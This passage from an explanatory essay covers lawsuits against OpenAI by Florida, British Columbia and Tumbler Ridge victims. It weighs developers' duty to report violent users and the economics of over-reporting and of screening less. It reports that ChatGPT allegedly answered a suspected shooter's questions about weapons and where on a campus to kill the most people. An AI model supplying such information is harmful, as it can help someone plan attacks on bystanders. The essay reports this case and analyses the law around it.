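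The complaint cites two violent cases, one of them a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Officials say that the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus he could kill the most people. In response to a related suit by a victim's family, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given facts widely available online and had not encouraged a crime, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). This defence is again the argument from marginal risk, which is much less convincing for a series of questions that together describe an attack than for a single question about ammunition.

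Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants OpenAI to alert the police when users seek information about committing violent crimes. Taken literally, that would be a very low threshold for referral, since it would include crime novelists doing research. A court could find OpenAI negligent for doing too little in these cases without setting any threshold, and other developers would then have to guess how much is enough.

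KSAT's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida also accuses OpenAI of putting speed to market and commercial gain ahead of its users' safety. OpenAI replied that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards, and that its models had repeatedly encouraged both suspects to seek help. The state has yet to prove its claim. Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that in September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI's development work. A separate criminal investigation was still open when the state sued.

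| Who is suing | Duty they say OpenAI had | OpenAI's answer so far | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge victims and families | Warn the police; sell a product that does not help plan violence | Canadian courts should hear the cases; public relations played no part | At least 37 suits in federal court in California; judge has ordered the release of chat logs |
| British Columbia | Avoid negligence that leaves the public with the bill | Canadian courts should hear the case | In the same court; the province opposes dismissal |
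| Florida | Tell the truth about safety; sell a safe product; avoid a public nuisance | ChatGPT gave public facts, did not encourage crime and urged users to seek help | In state court, with a request to stop OpenAI's development |

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit over a minor's conversations with a chatbot. The court held that the companies behind the chatbot plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. The ruling only let the case continue, and the person harmed was the user. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want to extend the duty to people who never used the product.

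Section 230 may not protect developers much here, because their own systems write the chatbot's replies. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor. It is less clear whether the law protects developers from the claim about warning the police, since that claim concerns what a company did with something a user wrote.

### Reporting too much and looking too little

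Liability can push a developer to report harmless people. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million if it fails to report someone who then attacks, but only $10,000 in staff time and complaints if it reports someone harmless. If *p* is the chance that a user is dangerous, reporting is cheaper whenever

*p* × $10,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $10,000,

which is true for any chance above about one in 1,000. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, about one in 63 of the people left after human review was dangerous. The company would save money by reporting all 5,081 of them, although 5,000 were harmless.

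If the company also had to pay $200,000 for each wrongful report, the break-even point would rise to about one in 51, and the company would need better evidence before it called the police. So a law that protects companies from lawsuits whenever they report in good faith could make over-reporting worse. Such protection does little harm for known child abuse images, where errors are rare, but for threats of violence it would remove one of the few costs the company bears when it wrongly sends police to someone's home.

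Critics of Bill C-34 expect fines to have a similar effect on speech. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms could suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation told MPs that companies would tend to remove more content because they couldn't predict which decisions the regulator would criticise. Companies would face the same uncertainty under a vague duty to report dangerous users.

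A company can also protect itself by knowing less. The Tumbler Ridge claims are strong partly because OpenAI's software flagged the account and its staff discussed it. A rival that had never screened for violence would have had no such records and could have argued that it knew nothing. If courts punish only companies that saw a danger and stayed silent, companies can most easily avoid punishment by looking for fewer dangers. Developers are already building products that prevent their own staff from seeing business customers' text. They are doing so because customers want privacy, but it will also reduce the developers' liability.

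The law on child abuse images could also discourage companies from looking for them, yet OpenAI and Anthropic do. That is encouraging, but these checks cost little, and no company wants to be known as a haven for such material. Reviewing ambiguous conversations about violence costs far more and earns companies less credit.

Lawmakers could reduce both risks by requiring a reasonable level of screening and review, and by judging companies on whether their reviewers followed a sound process, not on whether an attack happened. A developer that ignored violent chats would be as exposed to liability as one that read them and did nothing. A developer that investigated carefully but reached the wrong conclusion would have a defence. None of the laws in force requires this for threats of violence. Until one does, judges and juries will have to decide case by case what a careful developer should have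 done.
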